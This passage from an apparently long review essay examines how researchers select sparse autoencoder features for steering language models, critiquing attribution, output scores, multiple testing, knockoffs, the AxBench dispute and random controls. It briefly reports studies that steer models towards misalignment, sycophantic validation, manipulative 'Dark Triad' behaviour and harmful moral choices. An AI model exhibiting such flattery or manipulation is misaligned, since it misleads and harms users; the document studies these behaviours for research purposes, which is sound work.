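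The same feature ranked highest by attribution for both misalignment and inappropriate validation. Steering with it also had the strongest effect, raising misalignment by 53% and inappropriate validation by 40%. GPT-5 described the texts that activated it most as long-form political argument, and amplifying it made the model provocative and aggressive. Searching feature labels for "misalignment" or "flattery" would probably have missed it.

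The approximation fails when the slope changes a lot between the feature's actual level and its average. Suppose the completion is the single word "yes", the logit difference is 10, and one feature is responsible for all of it. Removing the feature would lower the probability of "yes" from 0.99995 to 0.5 and raise the loss by 0.69. But at a logit difference of 10 the loss is almost flat, with a slope of about -0.000045. Attribution therefore gives an increase of $10 \times 0.000045 = 0.00045$, about 1,500 times too low. Integrated gradients, which average the slope over the whole step, reduce this error but require more computation.

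Two other comparisons support attribution. Ronge and colleagues cite a footnote in which Templeton and colleagues report that attribution matches the effect of ablation much more closely than activation does. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* found that attribution predicted the effects of steering, which regression coefficients had overstated. Those interventions were tiny, though, changing the probability of the answer by a median of 0.02% to 0.09%. Attribution is a first-order approximation, which should be accurate for such small changes, so the result provides little evidence about the much stronger steering used in most experiments.

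### Output-based scores

The remaining scores come from amplifying a feature and looking at the model's next-token probabilities. Arad and colleagues first use a method called the logit lens to find $V_i$, the set of 20 vocabulary tokens that the feature's direction promotes most. They then use $V_i$ to define two scores.

The input score measures whether the feature is active on the same tokens that it promotes. If $T_i$ is the set of tokens on which the feature is most active across a sample of sentences, the score is the share of them that are also in $V_i$:

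$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T_i : t \in V_i\}|}{|T_i|}$$

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature strongly. They take the token from $V_i$ that the model now ranks highest, with rank $r$ and probability $p$, and compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{N}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

where $N$ is the size of the vocabulary. A score near 1 means that amplifying the feature makes one of its own tokens almost certain to come next.

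One feature in Gemma 2 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was 0.000005. Strong steering with it made the model repeat the word "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write coherent sentences about hair.

The target tokens come from the feature itself, so a high output score shows that the feature promotes those tokens, regardless of whether its label is accurate. The score suits concepts that a few words can express, because a feature that made the model praise bad poems in many different ways might not raise any single token by much. Features in later layers tend to score higher, so ranking all of a model's features by output score favours those layers.

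Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, drop the target tokens altogether. They take the $k$ most likely next tokens, with probabilities $p_j$, and measure how these change when they amplify a feature:

$$C_k(p) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j, \qquad \Delta C_k = C_k(p^{\text{steered}}) - C_k(p^{\text{unsteered}})$$

One method selects the features whose Δ Token Confidence is furthest from zero, whether positive or negative. In one paper's tests, this method found better features for steering than the output score did.

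The sign of the change in $C_k$ is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues treat a lower $C_k$ as higher confidence, which is correct when $k$ is 1 but not in general. With $k=3$, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a $C_3$ of about 3.1, while three equal probabilities of one third give about 1.1, even though the second distribution is much less certain. Their selection method avoids this problem by ignoring the sign. A more serious limitation is that the formula doesn't test whether a feature is related to the concept being studied, so a feature that makes the model repeat a punctuation mark can score as highly as one that changes the opinion expressed in its output.

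Some studies combine an output-based score with a difference in activation. *Look Before You Steer* (2026), a study of features related to refusal, takes the 300 features with the strongest activation contrast and then removes those with an output score below 0.01. In one Llama model, all 300 passed. The paper suggests that this model's dictionary was richer in relevant features, but the threshold may also have been too low for the model.

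### Four features under five methods

An invented example shows how far the rankings can diverge. Suppose a researcher wants to know why a model flatters people who show it bad poems. The researcher collects 100 poems, each with one flattering and one frank answer from the model, and scores four features:

| Feature | Label similarity to "flattery" | Cohen's $d$ | In the best two-feature probe | Attribution | Output score | Size of Δ Token Confidence |
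|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "sycophantic praise" | **0.82** | 1.5 | no | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| B: "exclamation marks" | 0.15 | **2.0** | **yes** | 0.02 | 0.30 | **2.5** |
| C: "a writer's hopes for their work" | 0.31 | 1.0 | **yes** | **0.80** | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| D: "openings of thank-you letters" | 0.40 | 0.2 | no | 0.00 | **0.70** | 1.2 |

Feature A has the best label and is active on the kind words in the flattering answers, but amplifying it hardly changes what the model writes. Feature B has the largest activation difference because the flattering answers contain more exclamation marks. It also has the largest effect on token confidence, since amplifying it makes the model write a string of exclamation marks.

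The probe leaves out A even though A has the second-largest $d$. Suppose that A and B have a correlation of $\rho = 0.75$ within each group, that the other features are uncorrelated, and that all activations follow bell curves with equal spread. Two features then separate the groups by a distance $D$, where

$$D^2 = \frac{d_1^2 - 2\rho\, d_1 d_2 + d_2^2}{1 - \rho^2}$$

B alone gives $D^2 = 4$ and an accuracy of 84%. Adding A gives $(4 - 4.5 + 2.25)/0.4375$, which is still 4, so A doesn't improve the accuracy. Adding C instead gives $4 + 1 = 5$ and raises the accuracy to 87%.

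Feature C has the highest attribution. On prompts in which people say how much a poem means to them, C is 2 units above its average, and each unit lowers the loss on the flattering answer, relative to the frank one, by 0.4. Feature D is at its average on these prompts, so its attribution is zero, even if changing it would strongly affect the answer. D has the highest output score because amplifying it makes the model write "wonderful" after almost anything.

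A researcher would do best to ablate C to explain the flattery, but could amplify D to make the model gush.

### Which claims each method supports

Sparse probing gives the strongest evidence that a feature is active when the concept is present, provided that the researcher tests the probe on new texts. A difference in activation ranks second because it can be large even when the feature misses many examples. Attribution gives some indirect evidence, since it depends partly on how active the feature is in the prompts. A label is only a hypothesis about when the feature is active, and the output score and Δ Token Confidence give no information about this.

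The order is nearly reversed for causal claims. Attribution comes first because it concerns the behaviour and prompts being studied, although it is an estimate. Output-based scores come next. They involve a real intervention, but on an unrelated prompt and usually at a strength the feature would not reach on its own. Activation differences and probes only supply candidates, as the test of 11 features in Gemma showed. Label search comes last. Wang and colleagues found that dictionaries with more accurate descriptions were only slightly better for steering. Across 90 sparse autoencoders, the rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.30, so the more interpretable of two dictionaries was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs.

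None of these methods establishes that a label is correct. Using the input and output scores together comes closest, because a feature that is active on a set of words and also promotes them is probably related to those words. But few features score highly on both, and neither score involves the human label. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that even a feature whose direction matches the true one may never become active when the concept is present. To support a label, the researcher has to test its predictions on texts not used to select the feature.

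## What agreement between selection methods shows

If a researcher selects flattery features by label, by difference in activation and by attribution, and steering gives the same result each time, that result is better supported than if they had used only one method. Any selection method can pick a feature unrelated to the concept. If different methods make this mistake at least partly independently, a result that holds across several of them is less likely to be due to it.

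Cases like the "coffee" feature that responds to "coffin" leave little doubt about the first premise. The second is where the argument can fail. Suppose two methods each pass a false feature 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both pass the same false feature 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If their errors coincide, both pass it 10% of the time and the second method has added nothing. For a correlation $\rho$ between the errors, the joint rate is

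$$p^2 + \rho\, p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the error rate of each method. With $p = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$ this gives 5.5%, so the second method removes less than half of the false features instead of nine tenths.

The benefit of agreement also depends on how rare real features are. If 20 of 1,000 candidates are real, a method that passes 80% of the real features and 10% of the false ones selects 16 real features and 98 false ones, so only 14% of its selection is real. Two such methods, if independent, agree on about 13 real features and 10 false ones, which raises the share to 57%. If the two methods pass exactly the same features, the share stays at 14%. Requiring agreement also loses real features. Five independent methods would all agree on fewer than 7 of the 20.

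Selection methods can also agree by picking different sets of features that give the same result when used for steering. The result then can't be due to a quirk of one feature, but it could still be due to the prompts, the dictionary or the judge.

### Why errors coincide

Selection methods often use the same data, feature dictionary or labels. A researcher may compute activation differences, fit a sparse probe and estimate attribution on one set of flattering and frank answers. If the flattering answers contain more exclamation marks, all three scores can favour an exclamation-mark feature. If the shared dictionary has no feature for flattery, every method will return whichever other feature scores best. If the researcher ranks features by activation and then keeps those whose labels sound right, a wrong label can mislead this procedure as easily as it can mislead a keyword search.

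The two output-based scores, for example, use similar setups. Arad and colleagues use the prompt "In my experience,", Wang and colleagues use "From my experience,", and both amplify the feature by a factor of 10. A feature that strongly affects how a sentence continues after those words, but affects little else, could do well on both scores. Their agreement would then be weak evidence that the feature matters when the model judges a poem.

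Methods that measure different things are more independent, but requiring them to agree can select the wrong features. Arad and colleagues looked at the few features with both a high input score and a high output score. Steering with one of these, whose top word was "contact", made the model write "lenses" over and over. Features with high input scores tended to promote words that often accompany their top word. They suggest that features with both scores high may be worse for steering than features with a high output score alone.

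### Reporting the best of several methods

Using more methods can also increase the risk of error if the researcher reports only the one that worked. Suppose steering has no real effect, and each of five independent methods has a 5% chance of producing a false positive. The chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23$$

The same five experiments can therefore be either weak or strong evidence, depending on the rule for claiming an effect:

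| The researcher claims an effect if | False positives, independent errors | False positives, identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| any of the five methods succeeds | 23% | 5% |
| at least three succeed | 0.1% | 5% |
| all five succeed | 0.00003% | 5% |

Independence between the methods makes false positives less likely under the strict rules and more likely under the lenient one. A reader who sees one successful method can't tell which row applies without knowing how many methods the researcher tried.

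### Testing a whole dictionary

The same problem occurs on a much larger scale within a single method. In a dictionary of 65,536 features, none of them related to flattery, about 3,277 would pass one test at $p < 0.05$, about 164 would pass two independent tests and about 8 would pass three. A researcher could present those eight as features that "three methods agree on" even though none of them is related to flattery.

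The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/65,536, or about 0.0000008, which keeps the chance of even one false feature below 5% but misses weaker effects. With 100 texts in each group, a feature passes the uncorrected test if its observed Cohen's $d$ is above roughly 0.28, and the corrected test if it is above about 0.70.

Often a researcher can tolerate a few false features in a long list. False discovery rate control limits the expected share of false features among those selected, instead of the chance of having any. The usual procedure, due to Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

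$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\,q}{m}$$

where $q$ is the tolerated share. The researcher then selects the first $k$ features. If $m = 65{,}536$, $q = 0.1$ and the procedure selects 200 features, the threshold is about 0.0003. Chance alone would put about 20 features below that threshold, which is 10% of 200. The basic version assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a particular way, and features in a dictionary can be related in many other ways.

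### Knockoffs

Model-X knockoffs are designed for correlated features. The method generates a fake copy of every feature, called a knockoff, without using the labels. Each knockoff has the same correlations with the other features as the original does. To be selected, a feature has to predict the label better than its knockoff does.

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied this to Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The dictionary had 32,768 features. Estimating all their correlations would have needed more sentences than features, so Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation. This step did not use the labels, so it could not favour features that matched them by chance.

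Enkhbayar then fitted one logistic regression to the 512 features and their 512 knockoffs together, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and computed for each feature

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the weight of the real feature and $\tilde\beta_j$ is the weight of its knockoff. If a feature carries no information about the label beyond what the other features provide, the regression has no reason to prefer it to its copy, and $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with $W_j$ below $-t$ is therefore an estimate of how many false ones lie above $+t$. The procedure picks the lowest threshold $t$ for which

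$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\max\left(1,\ \#\{j : W_j \ge t\}\right)} \le q$$

With $q = 0.1$, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed. For the inequality to hold, at most 11 features can have had $W_j \le -0.158$.

Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the features carry information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The second conclusion does not follow, because the procedure limits false selections but not misses, and a penalized regression can easily drop a useful feature that resembles another one. Enkhbayar also describes the features with the most negative $W_j$ as misleading, although under the method, uninformative features should have a negative $W_j$ half the time.

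Enkhbayar reports that the average $W$ of the selected features is 5.4 times the typical size of $W$ among the rejected ones, and treats this as a sign of real separation. But Enkhbayar selected the features for their large $W$, and taking the top quarter of pure Gaussian noise would already give a ratio of about 2.

The guarantee depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the real features. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian model, whereas SAE activations are never negative and are usually zero. The study used one random seed and measured its classifier's 77.4% accuracy on the same sentences used to fit it. Running the procedure on shuffled labels, where every selection is false, would be a simple check on the approximation.

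Knockoffs, like Bonferroni correction, do not filter out real differences that play no part in the behaviour. The securities features in DeLeeuw and colleagues' insider-trading comparison may reflect only such differences.

### The AxBench dispute

The best evidence that selection can change a study's conclusion comes from a dispute over whether SAEs work well for steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other ways of making a model write about a given concept. It tested two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts were the Neuronpedia labels of SAE features, so each concept came with a feature to steer.

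For each concept, the model answered ten ordinary instructions while Wu and colleagues steered it at 14 strengths. A judge scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on including the concept, on following the instruction and on fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. The researchers picked the best strength on five instructions and reported the score on the other five.

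SAEs averaged 0.165. Asking the model to include the concept scored 0.894, and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, scored 0.615.

Wu and colleagues knew that bad feature labels might explain the poor results, so they tried a second selection method. For each concept, they took 144 labelled texts and picked the feature in the dictionary that best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. They measured the separation by AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Reselection raised the AUROC on new texts from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

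Two selection methods thus agreed that SAEs steer poorly. But both choose a feature by when it is active, and neither checks what it does to the output. Arad and colleagues repeated the test on the larger model and left out features with low output scores. The table compares the scores for its two layers:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, feature chosen by label (Wu and colleagues) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
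| SAE, feature chosen by AUROC (Wu and colleagues) | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| SAE, feature chosen by label (Arad and colleagues' rerun) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, only output scores of at least 0.1 (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA (Wu and colleagues) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting (Wu and colleagues) | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement by comparing their filtered scores with the scores Wu and colleagues published. However, their own rerun scored higher than the published results even before filtering. Compared with the unfiltered rerun, filtering improved the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. At layer 31, about three quarters of the total increase came from rerunning the experiment. Arad and colleagues suggest that the rerun differed because they sampled different instructions or because the judge's scores are unstable.

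Filtering out a feature also removes its concept from the average, so the filtered average covers only the concepts whose features passed, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all of them. In a separate sample, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features. The result is good evidence that some SAE features steer well and that the output score helps to find them, but much weaker evidence that an SAE can compete with LoRA on a concept the user has chosen in advance.

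### A second reply

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) changed the labels as well as the selection. Their labels were the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They predicted that a post had a given tag if a feature was active on more than a threshold share of the post's tokens. They then matched features to tags using a version of the F1 score, which is high only if a feature is active on most posts with the tag and few without it. They dropped rare tags and features with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best pairs.

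On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as the LoRA reference but below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their settings by hand on one layer and seven forums, and held out another layer and four forums.

The LoRA reference score came from the original AxBench study and its concepts. Prompting also improved when Jørgensen and Hansen switched to the new labels, probably because "baseball" is easier to work into an answer than many automatic labels. LoRA might have improved too if they had retrained it with the new labels. They reply that easier labels alone would not explain why the gap between SAEs and prompting on the concept rating mostly closed.

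They also list the choice of steering strength as a difference, saying that Wu and colleagues used one strength for all features. But Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for each concept, so this probably doesn't explain the gap.

Removing the output score from Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure made little difference. This is surprising given Arad and colleagues' result, because the procedure then selected features by when they are active. Jørgensen and Hansen also compared their selected features with a random set, using the original Neuronpedia labels for both. The selected features still steered better, so the new labels did not fully explain their advantage. Selecting by activity may work well when the concept is a common topic and the feature matches it closely, and badly when the label loosely describes a token pattern.

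### Interpretability and steering

Wang and colleagues approached the dispute by comparing interpretability with steering across 90 SAEs. They found a weak rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau_b$ of about 0.298, 95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42) that varied with sparsity. It was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active features per token and slightly negative among those with 520 or 820. Each of these groups contained only 15 SAEs, so the exact values are uncertain.

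They then selected features by Δ Token Confidence and scored them with the AxBench method. The average score for Gemma 2 2B was 0.133 without selection, 0.233 with selection by output score and 0.328 with selection by Δ Token Confidence. They report an average improvement of 52.52% over selection by output score, but the averages in their table imply smaller improvements of 41%, 37% and 13% for the three models. The 52.52% may be an average of the percentage improvements for individual SAEs, which one SAE with a very low starting score can strongly affect.

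Wang and colleagues also searched for the best set of features for each SAE. They tested up to 18 sets across both directions, such as the top one to five features or the most extreme 1% to 20%, and kept the set that steered best. The highest of 18 independent noisy scores would on average be about 1.8 standard errors too high. These sets overlap, so the bias should be smaller, but some of the reported gain is probably luck. When they selected features by output score for comparison, they used sets of the same size, which controls for the number of features but not for the search over sizes.

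Wang and colleagues measure steering gain as a percentage of each SAE's starting score. After selection, its correlation with interpretability was -0.07, with an interval that includes zero, which they take to mean that interpretability stops mattering among the best features. But percentage gains depend on where an SAE starts. An SAE that rises from 0.20 to 0.40 gains 100%, and one that rises from 0.10 to 0.40 gains 300%, even though both reach the same score. More interpretable SAEs tended to start higher, which would lower their gains. Correlating interpretability with the final scores would test this conclusion more directly.

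All three replies therefore improve the score by choosing among features, and partly by choosing among concepts. They refute the general claim that SAE features are poor for steering, but none shows that SAEs steer better than prompting.

### The overlap in the Dark Triad study

A different kind of agreement appears in *Exploitation Without Deception*, the study that steered Llama 3.3 70B with features for the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The researchers had the model respond to 140 questionnaire items, once as a manipulative character and once as a kind one, and looked for the features that differed most. To check the result, they repeated the search with 15 interpersonal scenarios and answers they wrote themselves. Two of the top five "dark" features were the same in both searches, and "manipulation and control" ranked first each time.

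Two matches out of five may look unimpressive, but chance would almost never produce them. The paper does not state the size of the dictionary, but one of its features has the number 57,234, so there must be at least about that many. For two random sets of five from $N$ features, the probability of two matches is approximately

$$\frac{\binom{5}{2} \times 5 \times 4}{N^2} = \frac{200}{N^2}$$

With $N = 57{,}234$, that is about one in 16 million.

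The overlap between the two searches rules out random selection, which was already unlikely. Both searches used the same model, dictionary and contrastive method, and both compared ruthless text with kind text. A feature that is active whenever someone talks like a villain would appear in both, whether or not it affects the model's own choices. The overlap is a successful replication with new wording and good evidence that the top feature doesn't depend on the questionnaire, but it is not confirmation by an independent method.

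The researchers steered three features, only one of which, "manipulation and control", was among the two that recurred across searches. It had the smallest effect of the three on a set of 12 behavioural scenarios scored from 1 to 5. Steering it alone raised the average score from 1.38 to 1.57, while the two features that did not recur raised it to 1.72 and 1.70. This ranking is tentative because each condition had only five trials, but the recurring feature was evidently not the most effective of the three.

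For comparison, the researchers also searched the feature labels for words such as "narcissistic" and took the top three features, none of which were in the contrastive set. Both sets raised the model's scores on a personality questionnaire, but only the contrastive set raised its score on the behavioural scenarios, from 1.38 to 2.15. The label-search set scored 1.33. The paper concludes that features found by label change the model's self-reports but not its behaviour.

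The results on moral dilemmas do not fit this conclusion. The label-search features raised the share of harmful choices from 20% to 46% in one group of dilemmas and to 56% in the other. The contrastive features raised it to 48% and 50%. Reversing the contrastive features also raised the rates, to 40% and 36%, so the increase seen with both methods could be an effect of disturbing the model rather than evidence that dark features make it endorse harm.

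The researchers also chose the number of features and the steering strength by trying settings on the questionnaire and the behavioural scenarios. They then applied the best-performing setting to the label-search features, apparently without tuning them separately. A different strength might have changed the behavioural result.

### When methods disagree

Selection methods sometimes disagree without contradicting each other. A feature may detect a concept without promoting it in the output, so a probe selects it and output-based scores reject it. In AxBench, directions taken from probes had a detection AUROC of 0.940 and a steering score of 0.098. The researcher can report that the model represents the concept in that direction but that adding the direction has little effect on the output.

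If steering works with the features from one method and fails with those from another, the failure is evidence about the second set of features but very little evidence about the concept. Confusing the two is the mistake to avoid when reading AxBench. The positive result is stronger evidence if it holds on new prompts and the researcher also reports the failures. For flattery, a reasonable conclusion would be that some related features affect the answers and that a search of the labels did not find them.

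The hardest case is when two sets of features have opposite effects on the same answers. Averaging the effects would hide this conflict. The researcher can steer each feature separately to see whether one is responsible, and read new texts on which that feature is active. If the conflict remains, the evidence does not support a claim about "the deception features" as a group, although it may support claims about individual features.

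Berg and colleagues' experiment shows the opposite pattern. Suppressing any of the six features in their table increased claims of consciousness. All six probably came from one label search, and if so, they are not six independent confirmations. Attribution would be a better second method. The researcher would find the features that contributed most to the difference between yes and no answers to the consciousness question, without looking at the labels. If those features concerned deception, the result would support the original interpretation. If they concerned something else, such as descriptions of AI systems, and suppressing them produced just as many claims of consciousness, there would be less reason to think that the effect involved honesty.

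## Random controls

Even if several methods select the same features, other features might have had the same effect. Berg and colleagues, for example, do not report whether suppressing random features also increases claims of consciousness. In a random control, the researcher repeats the experiment with a random choice in place of the original one and changes nothing else. If the result stays the same, it did not depend on the original choice.

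### What to randomize

The explanation that a random control rules out depends on what the researcher randomizes:

| The researcher replaces | with | to rule out that |
|---|---|---|
| the selected features | random features from the same dictionary | most features in the dictionary have this effect |
| the steering direction | a random direction of equal length | any push of this size has this effect |
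| the direction and its strength | a random direction, at a strength that leaves the text equally coherent | the effect comes from damage to the text |
| part of the autoencoder | random weights that training cannot change | a dictionary can score this well without learning that part |
| the language model | the same architecture with random weights | the finding comes from the text or the method, not from what the model learned |
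| the labels on the texts | shuffled labels | the search or the classifier would find something under any labelling |

To make a random direction as long as the real one, $v$, the researcher draws each of the $D$ numbers in a vector $g$ from a bell curve and rescales the result:

$$r = \|v\|\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}$$

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction $r$ is almost perpendicular to any given direction. The typical size of their cosine similarity is about $1/\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the number of dimensions, or 0.016 for a model with 4,096 dimensions. Steering along $r$ may therefore mostly change activations in directions that the model hardly uses, so it can be easy for a feature to have a larger effect than $r$. A random feature from the dictionary is usually a harder test, because its direction is learned from the model's activations.

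Random features also need to resemble the features being tested in how often they are active and how many close neighbours they have. If the intervention multiplies a feature's activation, rarely active features will hardly change, and the control will be too weak. Neighbours matter because when two features have a cosine similarity of $c$, adding $\alpha$ along one also adds $\alpha c$ along the other. In Gemma 2 9B, *Look Before You Steer* found that refusal features with more close neighbours tended to need less steering to change the refusal rate (rank correlation -0.55). A feature with many close neighbours could therefore have a larger effect than random features with few, at the same steering strength, whatever it represents.

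A study with a random control still needs an unsteered condition. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the open model OLMo towards or away from social events in stories, and used one random direction as a control. At one strength, the random direction lowered the rate by 6.6 percentage points. Relative to that control, steering towards social events raised the rate by 23.7 points and steering away lowered it by 17.8. Relative to no steering, the changes were about 17.1 and 24.4 points, so the baseline determines which intervention looks stronger.

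### From saliency maps to dead salmon

Researchers used random controls on neural networks well before SAEs. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. They randomized the classifier's weights and also trained classifiers on shuffled labels. Some methods still produced much the same pictures, so those pictures could not have shown what the classifier had learned.

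Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, turned to probes. A powerful probe can memorize which label goes with which word, and its accuracy then reveals little about the language model. To measure this, they gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Their measure of selectivity is

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

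A probe with 95% accuracy on the real labels and 90% on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points. It may have memorized most of its answers from the training examples.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing from text, and the SAE features received interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. A later version of the paper, retitled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, limits the claim to "many settings" across several Pythia sizes and ways of randomizing the weights.

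One likely reason is that even an untrained model represents each word with its own vector, so an SAE can learn a feature for the word "coffee" that a labelling model will describe accurately. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers accepted the result but attributed part of it to the automated labelling. On that reading, simple features score too high, and the scores do not show that trained and untrained models have the same features.

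Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) generalize the argument in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The title refers to neuroscientists who showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found brain activity when they did not correct for the large number of tests. Méloux and colleagues propose that researchers apply each interpretability method to the same architecture with random weights and treat that result as the null hypothesis. They call this "a low bar" because a finding can pass the test and still be only one of several explanations that fit the network.

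### Sanity checks for sparse autoencoders

Running a method on an untrained model tests whether the method needs a trained one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the trained model and tests how much of the SAE has to be learned.

They began with artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data point by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with a dictionary of 3,200 features, aiming for 20 active at a time. They counted a true feature as recovered if some learned direction was close to it.

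When all the true features were equally common, three of the four SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of them. One of the three, BatchTopK, matched only 3 of the 3,200 true features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active on every input, recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

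Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features. It is less clear how often real SAEs fail this way. The artificial data have 20 active features in 100 dimensions, while the main SAEs in the rest of the paper have 160 in 2,304, which is much less crowded. The true features also occur independently, unlike concepts in text. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on a benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again came closest to the true ones.

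For real activations, where nobody knows the true features, they trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three partly random versions:

- In the Frozen Decoder, the feature directions $d_i$ are random and never change.
- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, each $d_i$ may move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- In the Frozen Encoder, the weights $w_i$ that detect each feature are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

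In the paper's main comparison, these baselines score 0.87 on interpretability (0.90 for fully trained SAEs), 0.69 on sparse probing (0.72) and 0.73 on causal editing (0.72). The interpretability score is the accuracy with which a language model, given only a feature's label, predicts which texts activate the feature. Sparse probing uses the single best feature for each concept. Causal editing is the *SAEBench* test of making a model place Paris in Japan.

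These figures make the baselines look stronger than any one of them was. The table gives the average of three training runs for BatchTopK on layer 12:

| | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

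The 0.69 apparently comes from the Frozen Decoder and the 0.73 from the Soft-Frozen Decoder. Training usually helped, but often by surprisingly little. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With only three runs each, there could easily be a real difference that went undetected in the remaining comparisons.

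The interpretability and sparse probing scores are also weaker evidence about random features than they seem. These scores depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and both decoder baselines have a trained encoder. The Frozen Encoder is the fairer test, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its features had an interpretability score above 0.7. On sparse probing, where guessing gives 0.5, its gain over chance was about 62% of the trained SAE's.

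The Soft-Frozen Decoder has more freedom than its name suggests. Suppose $r$ is a feature's random starting direction and $u$ is a meaningful direction perpendicular to it, both of length one. Training can produce

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

which satisfies the constraint and still has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $u$. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature has almost no chance of lying within 0.8 of any starting direction, but a feature need not match $u$ that closely to be useful. Their tests with tighter limits partly answer this objection. At a minimum similarity of 0.95, which allows at most 0.31 with $u$, causal editing fell only to 0.681.

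Several of the close matches on causal editing probably mean that neither the trained SAEs nor the baselines worked. The score averages how often an edit changes the target fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. One Llama baseline that explained none of the variance and was at chance on sparse probing scored 0.485. The trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 on Gemma's layer 19 and on Llama, which leaves Gemma's layer 12 as the only meaningful comparison.

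Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods, not of SAEs. That is a fair reading of the tests on real activations, because a metric that gives similar scores to learned and random directions cannot show which dictionary has better features. The results on artificial data, however, are evidence against three of the four kinds of autoencoder.

The paper goes too far in dismissing the exception. Partly random versions of TopK also did well on Gemma, which the paper takes as a sign that TopK's success was an artefact of the artificial data. But if these metrics cannot detect whether an SAE has found the true features, their results on Gemma cannot show that TopK failed to find them.

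The Frozen Decoder is the most useful warning for researchers who steer features, because its features can detect a concept fairly well even though their directions are random. A good label or probing score is therefore no evidence that $d_i$, the direction used for steering, represents the concept. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new type of SAE and reporting the gap between the SAE and each baseline on every metric. Training each SAE took them about 12 hours on one GPU.

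### Suppressing personal data

A steering study can apply the same test to individual features. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) examined a proposal to suppress the features that seem to encode personal data so that models stop repeating it. Earlier studies counted this as a success if the private text became less likely, but a large enough disturbance to the model could have that effect even if the features had nothing to do with private data.

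They fine-tuned three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on invented medical notes, each ending with a name, patient number, phone number and email address. They trained SAEs at three layers of each model, which gave 36 combinations of model, layer and type of data. For each combination, they chose the feature that, when suppressed, most reduced the probability of the private text, and tested it on 50 other patients with nine prompt formats.

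The intervention was $h' = h - 2 f_i(h)\,d_i$, which removes the feature's contribution and then pushes equally far in the opposite direction. The control used a random direction $r$ of length one:

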